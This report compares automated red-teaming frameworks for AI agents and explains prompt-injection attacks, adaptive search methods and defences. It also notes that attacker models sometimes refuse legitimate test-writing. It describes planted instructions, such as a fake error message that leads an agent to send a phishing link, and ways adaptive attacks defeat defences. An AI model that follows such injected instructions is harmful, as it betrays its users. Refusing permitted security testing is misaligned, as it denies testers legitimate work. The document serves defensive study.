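# Automated red-teaming frameworks for AI agents compared

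## What a red-teaming framework for agents consists of

Automated red teaming of AI agents means using software to attack an agent, with permission, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A red-teaming framework is any reusable software or published method that generates and runs these attacks. Some frameworks are libraries of ready-made tests, and others are language models trained to attack.

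An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as email, a browser, files or code, over several steps. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives a system message that sets its role and lists its tools, followed by the user's task. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has finished. The model receives all of this text as one sequence of tokens (fragments of words). Special markers show where the user's request ends and a tool's output begins, but the architecture does not separate the two, so an instruction inside an email is processed in the same way as an instruction from the user.

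Testers have to look for different things in an agent than in a chatbot. The classic attack on a chatbot is the jailbreak, a prompt the user writes to make the model comply with a request it should refuse. The tester can see whether it worked by reading the answer. With an agent, the harm is an action, such as sending a payment or deleting a file. The attacker may also be someone other than the user. In an indirect prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in content the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of the user's.

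To succeed, an attack must make the agent call the right function with the right arguments, sometimes several times, and not just write a compliant reply. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included an attack in which a travel assistant must book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal details. The attack never succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-4o, and often the agent completed only one of the two tasks.

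### One attack, part by part

Agents have other weaknesses, but prompt injection shows the parts of a test most clearly. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) explains its attack software with an example in which a user asks an agent to summarise an article that Bob posted on Slack and send the summary to Alice. The web page with the article also contains a planted instruction to send Alice a phishing link.

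The attacker's goal here is for Alice to receive the link. The test bed's builder normally writes the goal in advance and pairs it with a legitimate user task to make one scenario. Some goals look much more suspicious than others. Sending a colleague a link is close to what the agent is already doing, while emailing out a login code is not, and Debenedetti and colleagues found that attacks with abnormally sensitive goals rarely succeeded.

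The next component is the attacker, which writes the planted text. The simplest attacker is a fixed template with a slot for the goal. It can also be a person, a language model prompted to write attacks (the attacker model), a model trained for the purpose, or an optimisation program that swaps tokens one at a time. AUTOPI gives an attacker model a catalogue of 132 ways to construct an injection, which it works through one by one. In the Slack case, where the agent was the open-weight model Qwen3.6-35B, the seventh attempt succeeded. It was a line disguised as an error message from the web page.

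The text then has to be placed where the agent will read it. For the Slack agent, that is the article's page; elsewhere it may be an email body, a comment in program code or an advertisement beside a booking form. AgentDojo marks such places with placeholders in its simulated data. It also stores the sequence of tool calls that solves each user task, so that it places attacks only where the agent will look. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o, injections near the end of a tool's response worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%.

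The target is the whole agent under test, meaning the model, its instructions, its tools and any added defences. Adding a defence to the same model therefore creates a different target. Debenedetti and colleagues tried a defence in which GPT-4o chose the tools it would need before reading any untrusted data. An agent that has picked only "read email" cannot then send email, and the attack success rate fell to 7.5%.

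The judge decides whether the attack worked. It can be a program, a language model or, more slowly, a person. In the Slack case, a program inspects the simulated workspace after the run to see whether the link went to Alice. A language model could read the transcript instead, which would be easier to extend to new goals, but Debenedetti and colleagues rejected this because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the model that grades it. *GreyZone* (2026), a newer test bed for automated red-teaming services with ten applications and 46 scenarios, likewise relies on execution evidence and the state of the application, not on the agent's reply alone.

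The last part is feedback, the information the attacker receives after a failed attempt. At minimum, this is a single bit indicating whether the attempt reached its goal. Hofer and colleagues adapted a jailbreaking method called TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which an evaluator model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 by how far the agent showed an intention to follow the planted instruction. The attacker model receives that score, the agent's full reply and any tool calls the attempt triggered. Unlike a yes-or-no check, the score gives credit for near misses. It only guides the search, and AgentDojo's program still decides whether an attack succeeded.

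AUTOPI feeds back a diagnosis of why an attack failed. A model reads the transcript, assigns the failure to one of a fixed set of causes, such as the agent treating the text as mere data, and adds a sentence of explanation. Damianakis and Psounis call this model the "judge", although it does not decide whether the attack succeeded. Other work uses "judge" for the model that does decide this, so it is worth checking which meaning an author intends.

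### What the attacker can see, and whether it adapts

With white-box access, the tester has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a change in the input would shift the probability of a chosen output. With black-box access, the tester sends inputs and sees only outputs and visible actions. With grey-box access, the tester also sees some internal information, such as the log of tool calls or the program code, but not the weights.

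Authors apply these labels loosely. Damianakis and Psounis call AUTOPI black-box, but grey-box seems more accurate. AUTOPI works without the target's weights, its system prompt or any information about its defences, but after every attempt it reads a transcript that includes the agent's tool calls and everything the tools returned. An outside attacker who plants text on a web page would see none of that.

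The three levels also leave out what the attacker knows about the task, which Hofer and colleagues treat as a separate axis. A single-task attacker, such as AUTOPI, knows the user's exact request and the data around it and tailors the injection to them, while a task-universal attacker has to write one text that works for any request. Small pieces of knowledge can also affect success. Debenedetti and colleagues found that an injection that correctly named both the user and the model raised success from 45.8% to 47.7%, while a wrong guess at the user's name cut it to 23.2%.

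Fixed attacks come from a list written beforehand, while adaptive attacks change in response to how the target behaves. The two can be compared by attack success rate (ASR), which in its simplest form is the share of scenarios in which the attacker's goal was reached. Damianakis and Psounis ran AgentDojo's standard fixed template against Qwen3.6-35B and got an ASR of 10.4%. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the template succeeded in four of 97 sampled scenarios (4.1%). AUTOPI, an adaptive attack, succeeded in more than 70% of the AgentDojo scenarios it attacked, but it was allowed hundreds of attempts at each. Part of that gap comes from the extra attempts, since the template had only one, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts allowed per scenario (the attempt budget, or k).

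### AgentDojo

Researchers at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs built AgentDojo in 2024, and most papers on attacks and defences for agents now report results on it. It simulates four settings: an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a state, such as an inbox, a calendar or an account balance, that the agent's tools read and change. A user task is an ordinary request with a program that checks whether the agent fulfilled it, and an injection task is an attacker's goal with its own check. Within each setting, AgentDojo combines every user task with every injection task.

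Because the two checks are separate, AgentDojo yields three figures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody attacks. Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which it still solves the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal. The attack success rate alone can make a less capable agent look more secure than it is. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow the injected instructions.

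The benchmark has grown from 629 pairs in the 2024 paper to 949 in version 1.2.2, which Damianakis and Psounis used. All of the growth is in one suite.

| Suite | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs in the 2024 paper | Pairs in version 1.2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6, later 14 | 240 | 560 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 | 144 |
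| Total | 97 | 27, later 35 | 629 | 949 |

The extra workspace goals came from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. According to the catalogue entry for its *AgentDojo-Inspect* (2025), the institute wrote new injection tasks about stealing data in bulk, and the original project then adopted them. They raised workspace's share of the pairs from 38% to 59%. Damianakis and Psounis call workspace the hardest suite to attack, so the change should lower the average attack success rate even if no agent has improved.

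The software around the model also affects the results. Inspect Evals, a collection of evaluations from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), includes its own version of the *AgentDojo* benchmark, in which the institute's software runs the agent and calls the tools. For the same GPT-4o model under the same fixed attack, the page for this version lists results of 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in the new version. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures are 7.3% and 8.5%.

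### IPI Arena

The other recurring test bed came from a public contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) Arena, which the security company Gray Swan AI ran with UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the first edition, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against each model.

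The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 with tool-using agents in areas such as shopping and health care, 15 with coding agents, and 8 with agents that operate a screen by mouse and keyboard. Each scenario starts with a prepared conversation that leads up to the moment when the agent reads the attacker's text. The agent then has one turn, in which it can make any number of tool calls. Contestants could read the prepared conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. That is fair with respect to attackers' knowledge but less so with respect to their effort, because successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts and showed no sign of levelling off.

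An attack in the IPI Arena must also stay hidden. Users mostly read an agent's final message and not its log, so an injection that the agent mentions to its user has only partly succeeded. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, a program checks for the harmful action and a language model then scores the final message. Another 7 scenarios use only the program, and 2 use only the model. The model gives scores from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always include concealment, and each score must exceed 7. Dziemian and colleagues based this threshold on experience with earlier contests and did not tune it on this data.

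Part of the verdict therefore depends on a model's judgment, which AgentDojo's designers avoided. When Damianakis and Psounis attacked the released scenarios, they used a single model, Qwen3.6-35B, as target, attacker, judge and tool simulator. That makes the experiment cheap to repeat, but a blind spot in the model could affect every role.

The share of attempts that succeeded in the contest itself ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Contestants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that entered the final results (the other four belonged to a warm-up round).

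A figure labelled "IPI Arena" may come from replaying a fixed set of attacks from the contest or from attacking its scenarios afresh. According to Damianakis and Psounis, Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set for their own reports. Damianakis and Psounis instead attacked the released scenarios with an adaptive method. Gray Swan published the scenarios and the software but held back nearly all the winning attacks. The public received 95 that had beaten an open-weight Qwen model and failed to transfer to any closed model. Developers received the attacks on their own models and on open-weight ones, and the two government institutes received everything. The contest continues, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Dziemian and colleagues had planned new scenarios for each round.

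### Two meanings of "agentic red teaming"

The phrase is also used for AI agents that attack computer networks, such as ARTEMIS. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) compares ARTEMIS with ten professional penetration testers on a university network of about 8,000 machines. ARTEMIS found nine valid vulnerabilities and placed second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. CAI and PentestGPT are similar tools, and *Red-Teaming the Agentic Red-Team* (Pasquini, Bazyli and colleagues, 2026) groups twelve tools of this kind under the name "agentic-red-teams".

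In all of these, the agent attacks a network or a machine, whereas in a framework like AUTOPI the agent is the target. Comparison tables sometimes list both kinds together, but their results have no common unit. For example, Lin and colleagues scored each vulnerability by its severity and technical difficulty and added up the points. They had no fixed set of scenarios to divide by, so they could not calculate an attack success rate.

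Agents that attack networks are easy to confuse with frameworks for testing agents, because a network-attacking agent can be a target too. Pasquini and colleagues played the defender and planted deceptive material for the twelve tools to find. With ten of them, they could get from the tool's isolated working environment to its operator's computer. Their study is an example of red-teaming agents as this report uses the term, but the tools they attacked are not frameworks for testing agents.

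## How much of the testing is automated

Red-teaming an agent involves at least six jobs: choosing the attacker's goals, writing the attacks, placing them and running the agent, adapting after a failure, judging each result, and interpreting the results for the system that people will use. Every kind of tool automates some of these jobs and leaves the rest to a person, so calling a tool "fully automated" doesn't specify which jobs the software does.

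### Fixed probe libraries

The simplest tools run attacks that people wrote in advance. garak, a widely used open-source scanner from NVIDIA, mostly works this way. According to *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026), each garak probe holds test prompts for one kind of weakness, such as prompt injection, bias or made-up facts. A harness runs the probes and passes the target's replies to detectors, which check them for signs of that weakness. Dheekonda and colleagues work for Dreadnode, a security company with a competing product, so their complaints about other tools deserve some caution.

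With a fixed library, the user picks the probes, connects the target from the command line and reads the results, without having to write any attacks. The software runs the prompts and does the first round of judging, but it doesn't adapt its attacks to the target's responses. If the target refuses a prompt, the scanner moves on to the next one. This makes runs cheap and easy to compare, which helps developers check whether an update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. A clean result shows only that the target resists those particular prompts.

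### Configurable toolkits

PyRIT (Python Risk Identification Toolkit), an open-source framework from Microsoft, can write new attacks during the test. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) describes it as a pipeline in which a dataset holds the prompts or objectives and an orchestrator manages the attack. In the simplest case, the orchestrator sends each prompt once and records the reply.

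A multi-turn attack links an attacker model, a target and a scorer, which is often another language model. The orchestrator gets a message from the attacker model and sends it to the target, sometimes after a converter has translated or encoded it. The scorer then rates the reply, either as a yes or no or on a scale from 1 to 5. The attacker model uses the outcome to write its next message, and the loop continues until a reply is scored as a success or the turns run out. PyRIT has several strategies for this loop, including Crescendo, which starts with harmless requests and gradually escalates, and TAP, the tree search that Hofer and colleagues adapted for agents.

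Once someone has set up this chain, the software writes, sends and adapts attacks and scores the results without help. But according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, an expert still has to define the objectives, choose the strategy and keep the attack prompts up to date. The expert also has to find suitable attacker and scorer models, which takes trial and error because many established models refuse to write attacks. PyRIT connects directly to models from OpenAI and Azure and to generic web endpoints, but connecting it to an agent, a coding environment or an AI browser takes custom code.

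With Promptfoo, the user lists the target and the tests in a configuration file, plugins generate the attacks, and the tool grades the replies. DeepTeam, an open-source Python library from the company Confident AI, divides the work similarly. The user chooses weaknesses and attack methods from its lists and writes a short function that passes each attack to the target.

The user's choices at this stage affect what the software finds. *Attack Atlas* (2024), an early review by practitioners, notes that the attacks from TAP and PyRIT depended on the target model used during the search, the seed data and how the user prompted the component models. TAP and a simpler method called PAIR, in which an attacker model keeps rewriting one prompt, also tended to produce similar attacks and to drift from the goal.

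### What PyRIT can test in an agent

The Cloud Security Alliance tried PyRIT against a list of agent threats it had drawn up with the OWASP AI Exchange, a security community project. PyRIT can send prompts that claim the user has become an administrator, plant a false memory or shift the agent's goal over several turns. It then scores the agent's written replies.

PyRIT has no built-in way to observe a tool call, a changed file or a stored memory, so the Alliance rates its support for testing tool misuse as partial. An agent that makes a forbidden payment and then writes a polite refusal would pass a test based only on its replies, while a chatbot that falsely claims to have made the payment would fail.

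According to the Alliance, PyRIT also doesn't support tracking an agent's internal state or testing several agents that work together. It supports long tasks only partially, because it can hold a long conversation but has no function for detecting that an agent's behaviour is drifting, so a person has to search the logs for signs of drift. A team can fill some of these gaps by connecting PyRIT to the agent's logs or to a simulated environment, which again means writing code.

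The Alliance also puts PyRIT's coverage at more than 95% for core red-teaming work, 80% for testing agents through prompts, and 40% for checking an agent as a whole system. These figures are best read as expert ratings. The Alliance configured PyRIT with GPT-4 endpoints, and the success rates it prints for two sets of 20 prompts appear to illustrate the output format. The list of gaps is more reliable than the percentages because the gaps follow from PyRIT's design, in which the tool receives only text and so cannot check actions.

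### An agent that runs the toolkit

Dheekonda and colleagues try to automate the setup. Their product is an agent that an operator instructs in plain language through a terminal. The agent picks an attack, sets its parameters, writes and runs a Python script, and produces a report that rates the severity of each finding. It can use more than 45 attack methods, 450 transforms (functions that rewrite a prompt, like PyRIT's converters) and 130 scorers. The operator can then ask for a different attack or transform without describing the target again.

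Operators who write instructions in plain language still have to make some technical decisions. In the main worked example, the operator's short instruction specifies the attack method, the target, the goal and the number of iterations. An operator unsure which method to use can ask the agent to recommend one, but Dheekonda and colleagues have not compared its recommendations with an expert's choices.

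In their case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, a mid-size open-weight model that Meta released in April 2025. The operator gave the agent 68 goals from Dreadnode's own datasets, covering harmful content and bias. The agent ran three attack methods (TAP, Crescendo and a graph-based method related to TAP), each with four transforms and once with none. It carried out 674 attacks, made up of 7,727 trials, in about three hours, without anyone writing code. Dheekonda and colleagues report a success rate of 85%.

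They do not define that 85%, and their results table makes it look too high. Of the 674 attacks, the table lists 401 as jailbreaks (59.5%), 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. It also lists 573 "findings", which is 85% of 674. But only 421 attacks fully or partly succeeded, so at least 152 findings must come from attacks listed as refusals, and the table rates exactly 152 findings as low severity. The 59.5% is therefore the better estimate of how often an attack worked, though it depends on a single model, Kimi K2, which both wrote and judged the attacks.

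The case study also provides little evidence about agents. It was a jailbreak test of a model, Llama Scout, which had no tools to misuse, and the attacks aimed only to make it write certain texts. Dreadnode's catalogue includes attacks on tools and on groups of agents, but the case study used none of them. Attacks on Llama Scout had a reported success rate of 80% even without any transform, which suggests it was a fairly easy target.

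The paper's title claims a reduction "from weeks to hours", but only the three hours were measured. No team did the same assessment by hand for comparison. Dheekonda and colleagues add that the three hours covered a limited set of attacks and goals, and that a full assessment takes days. They also warn that the agent can misread an objective or choose a poor strategy, that automatic scorers make mistakes, and that no catalogue covers every possible attack. Operators can correct individual verdicts, and the software then recalculates the totals. Someone still has to decide which of the 232 findings rated "critical" matter for a real product.

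In an interview for Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, Dheekonda said that the model operating the tool sometimes refuses to build a legitimate test because it classifies the operator's objective as harmful. This happens with sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical and biological weapons, which is why the case study used a Kimi model. An operator who chooses a more cautious model may therefore lose coverage where a failure would do the most damage. Dheekonda also said that skilled people still do better at long chains of reasoning, social engineering that depends on context, and attacks with little precedent.

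### A system that revises its own strategy

PyRIT and the Dreadnode agent search within attack methods that people designed. *Agent Hacks Agents* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) automates some of the thinking behind such methods. Its system, AHA, tries to identify why an attack succeeds so that it can apply the same idea elsewhere.

AHA runs in a loop. A "researcher" agent picks a test case and decides whether to look for a new weakness or follow up a known one. A second agent writes down a hypothesis about why the target will fail and an observation that would refute it. A third agent designs an attack to test the hypothesis, and the software runs the attack on the target in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents damage. A fourth agent reads the log and marks the hypothesis as confirmed, refuted or undecided. Because the hypothesis is recorded before the attack runs, the explanation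 can't be made up afterwards to fit the result. Every ten rounds, a critic agent reviews the collected notes for gaps and for attacks that only exploit the scoring.

Mao and colleagues call an explanation of this kind a vulnerability concept. AHA keeps one only if it has at least three confirmations, at least one of them from a successful attack, and a high enough confirmation rate. With *c* confirmations in *n* conclusive tests, the rule is

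(*c* + 1) / (*n* + 2) ≥ 0.6.

A concept confirmed in three of four tests scores 4/6, or 0.67, and AHA keeps it. A concept confirmed in three of five scores 4/7, or 0.57, and needs more evidence. In one example, the attack was a series of routine configuration edits that together removed a security check from a software project. AHA stores the idea that individually harmless changes can jointly disable a control, whereas a conventional tool would store the edits themselves. The idea also worked on a new task.

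To test the concepts, Mao and colleagues froze them and allowed one attack on each unseen case. AHA succeeded in 47.0% of these cases on average, against 32.8% for the best of five other automated methods. The explanations seem to contribute, since success fell by 13 points on average when Mao and colleagues removed the requirement to state what would refute a hypothesis. In one setting, removing the critic hardly changed success during the search (74.0% against 72.5%) but cut success on unseen cases by nearly 18 points.

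AHA's lead looks smaller in two other comparisons. AHA's researcher ran on Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while most of the rival methods generated their attacks with Qwen-3.7-Max. Mao and colleagues reran AHA with the Qwen model against one target model and compared it with four of the five rivals. It tied with the best of them on one benchmark (70.0%), led by about one point on another (53.1% against 52.0%), and kept a clear lead only on the third (33.9% against 23.2%). They also replayed the attacks that the benchmarks' makers had published. Averaged over the same settings, these attacks succeeded about 37% of the time, more often than those of any of the five rival methods.

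Mao and colleagues tested what they describe as production agents, using the software of Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. But they ran that software with models from MiniMax, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, and switched off its approval prompts. The results do not show how either product performs with its maker's own models and a user who has to approve risky steps.

### Which jobs remain

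AHA comes closest to being fully automated, but people did a lot of the work before the loop started. Three existing benchmarks provided the tasks, the harmful goals and the rules for judging. Mao and colleagues built the sandboxes, set the thresholds, wrote the agents' instructions and, for attacks through planted content, supplied examples from the IPI Arena. They also designed the repairs based on the concepts.

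| Job | garak | PyRIT | Dreadnode's agent | Agent Hacks Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | User picks probes | User | User, or a ready-made dataset | Makers of the benchmarks |
| Writing attacks | Mostly the library's authors, in advance | User or attacker model | Attacker model | Attack-designing agent |
| Placing and running | User connects the target; tool runs the probes | User connects the target, often with custom code; tool runs the attack | Agent writes and runs the script | Researchers build the sandbox; software runs the attack |
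| Adapting after failure | Mostly nobody | Attacker model, within the user's chosen strategy | Attacker model; operator or agent can switch methods | Researcher agent and its helpers |
| Judging | Detectors | Scorer chosen by the user | Automatic scorer; user can overrule it | Judge supplied with the benchmark |
| Interpreting | User | User | Agent drafts a report; user decides what matters | Agents explain the cause; researchers design repairs |

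Dreadnode's claim of "no human-written code" is true of the case study but covers only part of one column. People still choose the goals in all four frameworks, and how they phrase those goals can change the result. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) measured how much in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They took five sets of instructions from real exercises with human red teamers and had a model rewrite each one for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An attacker model wrote 100 attacks from each version, refined them with PAIR and tried them on five target models, for 22,500 attacks in all. Only the instructions varied, and another model judged the replies.

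Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples, and 14.4% of the time when they didn't. Instructions that formally defined the harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones. Specific instructions sometimes did worse. When they named a severe physical harm precisely, success against GLM-5.2, the best-guarded target, dropped from 13.9% to 5.3%. The pattern held when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a leading proprietary model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

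The paper concludes that nobody can interpret a success rate without seeing the instructions behind it, which goes further than its data support. In its statistical model, the measured features of the instructions explain about 6% of the variation in outcomes, and adding the kind of harm, the original template and the target raises that to only about 10%. The findings on examples and definitions are weaker than the others because they rest on differences among five original texts, which also differ in other ways. A model always played the red teamer, and the targets were models without tools, so the size of the effect for human red teamers or for agents is unknown. Still, a gap of seven percentage points is large when the average rate is about 17%, and two teams could easily produce it by wording their instructions differently.

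### Do automated attackers do better than people?

The most cited figures on this question come from *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025). The paper analysed 214,271 attempts at 30 challenges by 1,674 users of Crucible, a free training site where people attack language models, from February 2024 to March 2025. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%.

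These success rates are the share of user-challenge pairs that ended in a solution, where each pair is one user and one challenge that the user tried. Across the whole dataset, fewer than 2% of individual attempts succeeded. Mulla and colleagues classed a pair as automated if the user had used any automation on that challenge. Of the 347 automated pairs, 187 also included manual sessions. These mixed pairs had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 76.9% for the 160 purely automated pairs.

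Mulla and colleagues sorted the sessions in a way that favours automation. They had no record of who used a script, so they inferred it from behaviour. They first counted sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with 10 or fewer as manual. A classifier and two language models then sorted the less obvious cases, and the classifier relied most on the number of requests. Someone who lost interest after three tries therefore counted as a failed manual attacker, while someone who kept going for hours was more likely to count as automated, so part of the 22-point gap probably reflects persistence.

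Users also chose their own methods, and people who can write an attack script may well be more skilled or motivated than visitors overall, 41% of whom never solved a challenge. A fair test would assign people to each method at random and give both groups the same time. On some challenges, though, manual attackers who succeeded were often about five times faster than automated ones.

The data do support the narrower conclusion that scripts help when a challenge calls for trying many variations systematically. They do not show that software can replace the person, because in most of these cases a person presumably had the idea and wrote the script. Dheekonda and colleagues nevertheless cite the 69.5% as a reason to build an agent that chooses the attacks itself. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Crucible study, and Dreadnode runs the site.

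*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports a contest in which more than 500 people attacked defended systems online. Together they succeeded in every scenario, while a fixed set of attacks succeeded in none. The comparison favored the people, since there were hundreds of them and they could keep changing their approach, but it shows how little a tool can find if it only replays a list of attacks.

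### Adapting matters more than volume

In their main experiment, Nasr and colleagues let the attacking software change its approach too. They tested it on twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

The automated attacks repeat the same four steps. The attacker proposes candidate texts, scores how well each one worked, selects the best and updates its method. The update can use gradients, reinforcement learning that trains the attacker model, or a search in which a language model suggests changes to the best candidates so far.

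Spotlighting, one of the defences, uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. Another, Prompt Sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The fixed attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. One successful injection presented the attacker's task as a step that the agent had to complete before the user's own task. Repeating the user's request does not help against that, because the attacker's task looks like part of carrying out the request.

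A fixed list of prompts can reveal such a weakness only if its author anticipated it. Running the list again can find something new only if the target responds differently, and adding similar prompts may help little if the defence blocks all prompts of that kind. A large number of attacks, such as Dreadnode's 7,727 trials, is therefore weak evidence of thorough testing unless the report also explains how the attacker responded to failure.

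Nasr and colleagues, however, did not separate the effect of adapting from that of effort. Their attackers had large computing budgets as well as feedback, because they wanted to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. Mao and colleagues provide some evidence that the two can be separated. During its search, AHA made 594 attack attempts across all the Claude Code settings and 634 across the Codex ones, while each rival method made between 826 and 3,365, yet AHA did better on unseen cases. These counts leave out the work AHA's agents did between attempts, so it may not have used less computing overall, but it achieved more per run against the target.

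The twelve-defence study also depended heavily on people. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work, tuned it, and checked the successes by hand to rule out any that had only exploited flaws in the scoring. A security team that runs the same search software with default settings will probably get lower success rates, which would not prove that its agent is safe.

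## Black-box attackers that search by trial and feedback

An adaptive black-box attacker can learn only from the target's visible behaviour. Most early attempts fail, and the attacker can't rank the failed texts if it knows only that they failed. TAP addresses this by having a second model grade the failures. AgentVigil and AutoDojo try each text on many scenarios and count the successes, and PIMiner reuses strategies that worked on earlier targets.

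### TAP

Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Attacks*, introduced TAP as a way to jailbreak chatbots. The search starts from a request that the target should refuse, and each round has four steps:

1. The attacker model writes several variants of each prompt it is working on, with the earlier attempts in view.
2. An evaluator model discards the variants that look unlikely to work, before the target sees them.
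3. The target answers the remaining variants and the evaluator scores the answers. If one of them is a successful jailbreak, the search ends.
4. Otherwise, the highest-scoring prompts go into the next round, until the rounds run out.

TAP extends PAIR's single chain of rewrites into a tree. Mehrotra and colleagues tested what the tree adds by removing parts of it. Without branching, with only one variant per round, success against GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%. Without pruning, success stayed within 12 points of the full method, but the search needed nearly twice as many queries. Branching therefore contributes most to finding jailbreaks, while pruning reduces the number of queries. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of the requests with an average of 28.8 queries, compared with 60% and 37.7 queries for the best earlier method. All of these targets are old models that only had to write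 forbidden text.

In the version that Hofer and colleagues built for AgentDojo, the attacker model works from the attacker's goal, the user's task and a catalogue of injection strategies. The search has three starting points. In each round, the attacker model writes three variants of each surviving text, and only the best eight are kept. The search runs for at most five rounds and stops early if the evaluator's average score for a text passes a threshold. Hofer and colleagues dropped the second step because it did not help with prompt injections.

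The study ran four independent searches on each of 80 task pairs, with GPT-5 as the attacker model, and tried each finished injection six times. The attack success rate was 44.6% against Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, nearly double that of the gradient method the study also tested. Against GPT-5 the rate was 4.5%, although at least one search succeeded on about 14% of the pairs.

A task-universal version of TAP writes a wrapper that fits around any goal, and scores it on 18 training pairs. Its average success rates (45.2% and 4.7%) were almost the same as TAP's, but against GPT-5 it succeeded at least once on 30% of the pairs. However, on the travel suite, which Hofer and colleagues kept out of the training pairs, its success rate against GPT-5 was zero.

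The search can go wrong because of errors by the evaluator. Hofer and colleagues compared the evaluator's ratings with the results of AgentDojo's program and found that it missed no real successes but reported many false ones. Only 52.3% of the attacks it rated successful against Qwen3-4B had worked, and 29.4% of those against GPT-5. The search stops based on the same scores, so it can end early with an injection that does nothing.

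The attacker model can also refuse. When GPT-5-mini wrote the attacks, 37% of the unsuccessful searches ended with an empty injection and another 10% with a refusal. Some of its injections warned the agent not to trust them. Hofer and colleagues then described the job to the attacker as a security assessment in a sandbox, and told the evaluator to give the lowest scores to injections that the agent refused to follow. These changes cut the combined share of empty injections and refusals from 47% to 23%.

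A weaker attacker model succeeds less often, even when it complies. Replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini as the attacker lowered the success rate against Qwen3-4B from 44.6% to 36.6% for tailored injections, and from 45.2% to 10.7% for the reusable wrappers. A low success rate from TAP may therefore reflect a weak attacker model, so a team that reports one needs to name the model. All of these agent results come from a single benchmark.

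### AgentVigil

*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) borrows from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software by feeding it large numbers of altered inputs. It starts with a pool of injection templates, called seeds, from research papers and online sources. The templates have slots for the model's name, the user's task and the attacker's goal.

In each round, the software picks a seed and has a small helper model, GPT-4o-mini, change it in one of five ways, chosen at random. The helper can shorten, expand or rephrase the seed, write something new in the same style, or merge it with a second seed. The software tries the result on a sample of scenarios and adds it to the pool with a score. The only feedback is whether the attack succeeded in each scenario. If a new text succeeds in *s* of *t* scenarios, and *b* of those had resisted every earlier text, its score is

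(*s* + *w* × *b*) / *t*.

The weight *w* sets the size of the reward for breaking new scenarios. Without this reward, the search would favour texts that keep succeeding on the same easy scenarios.

To choose the next seed, the software adds a bonus to each score:

priority = score + *c* × √( ln(*N* + 1) / (*n* + ε) ).

Here *n* is the number of variants descended from the seed (its "visits"), and *N* is the sum of these counts over the pool. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favors untried seeds over proven ones, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. The bonus shrinks as a seed produces more variants, so the search eventually switches from even a good seed to one it has hardly explored.

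The following example uses invented numbers for a simplified pool of three seeds, with *c* = 0.5, *N* = 11 and ε small enough to ignore.

| Seed | Score | Visits | Bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.50 | 8 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| Q | 0.40 | 2 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| R | 0.10 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

P has the best score, but the software picks Q. Suppose the helper rephrases Q, and the new text succeeds in 9 of 20 scenarios, including 3 that no earlier text had broken. With *w* = 0.5, the new text scores (9 + 1.5) / 20 = 0.525 and joins the pool as the highest-scoring seed. Q now has three visits, so its bonus drops to 0.46.

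Wang, Siu and colleagues call this Monte Carlo Tree Search, a name best known from game-playing programs. AgentVigil uses the tree only to record which text came from which, so that each new variant counts as a visit to all its ancestors. It chooses a text by ranking the whole pool.

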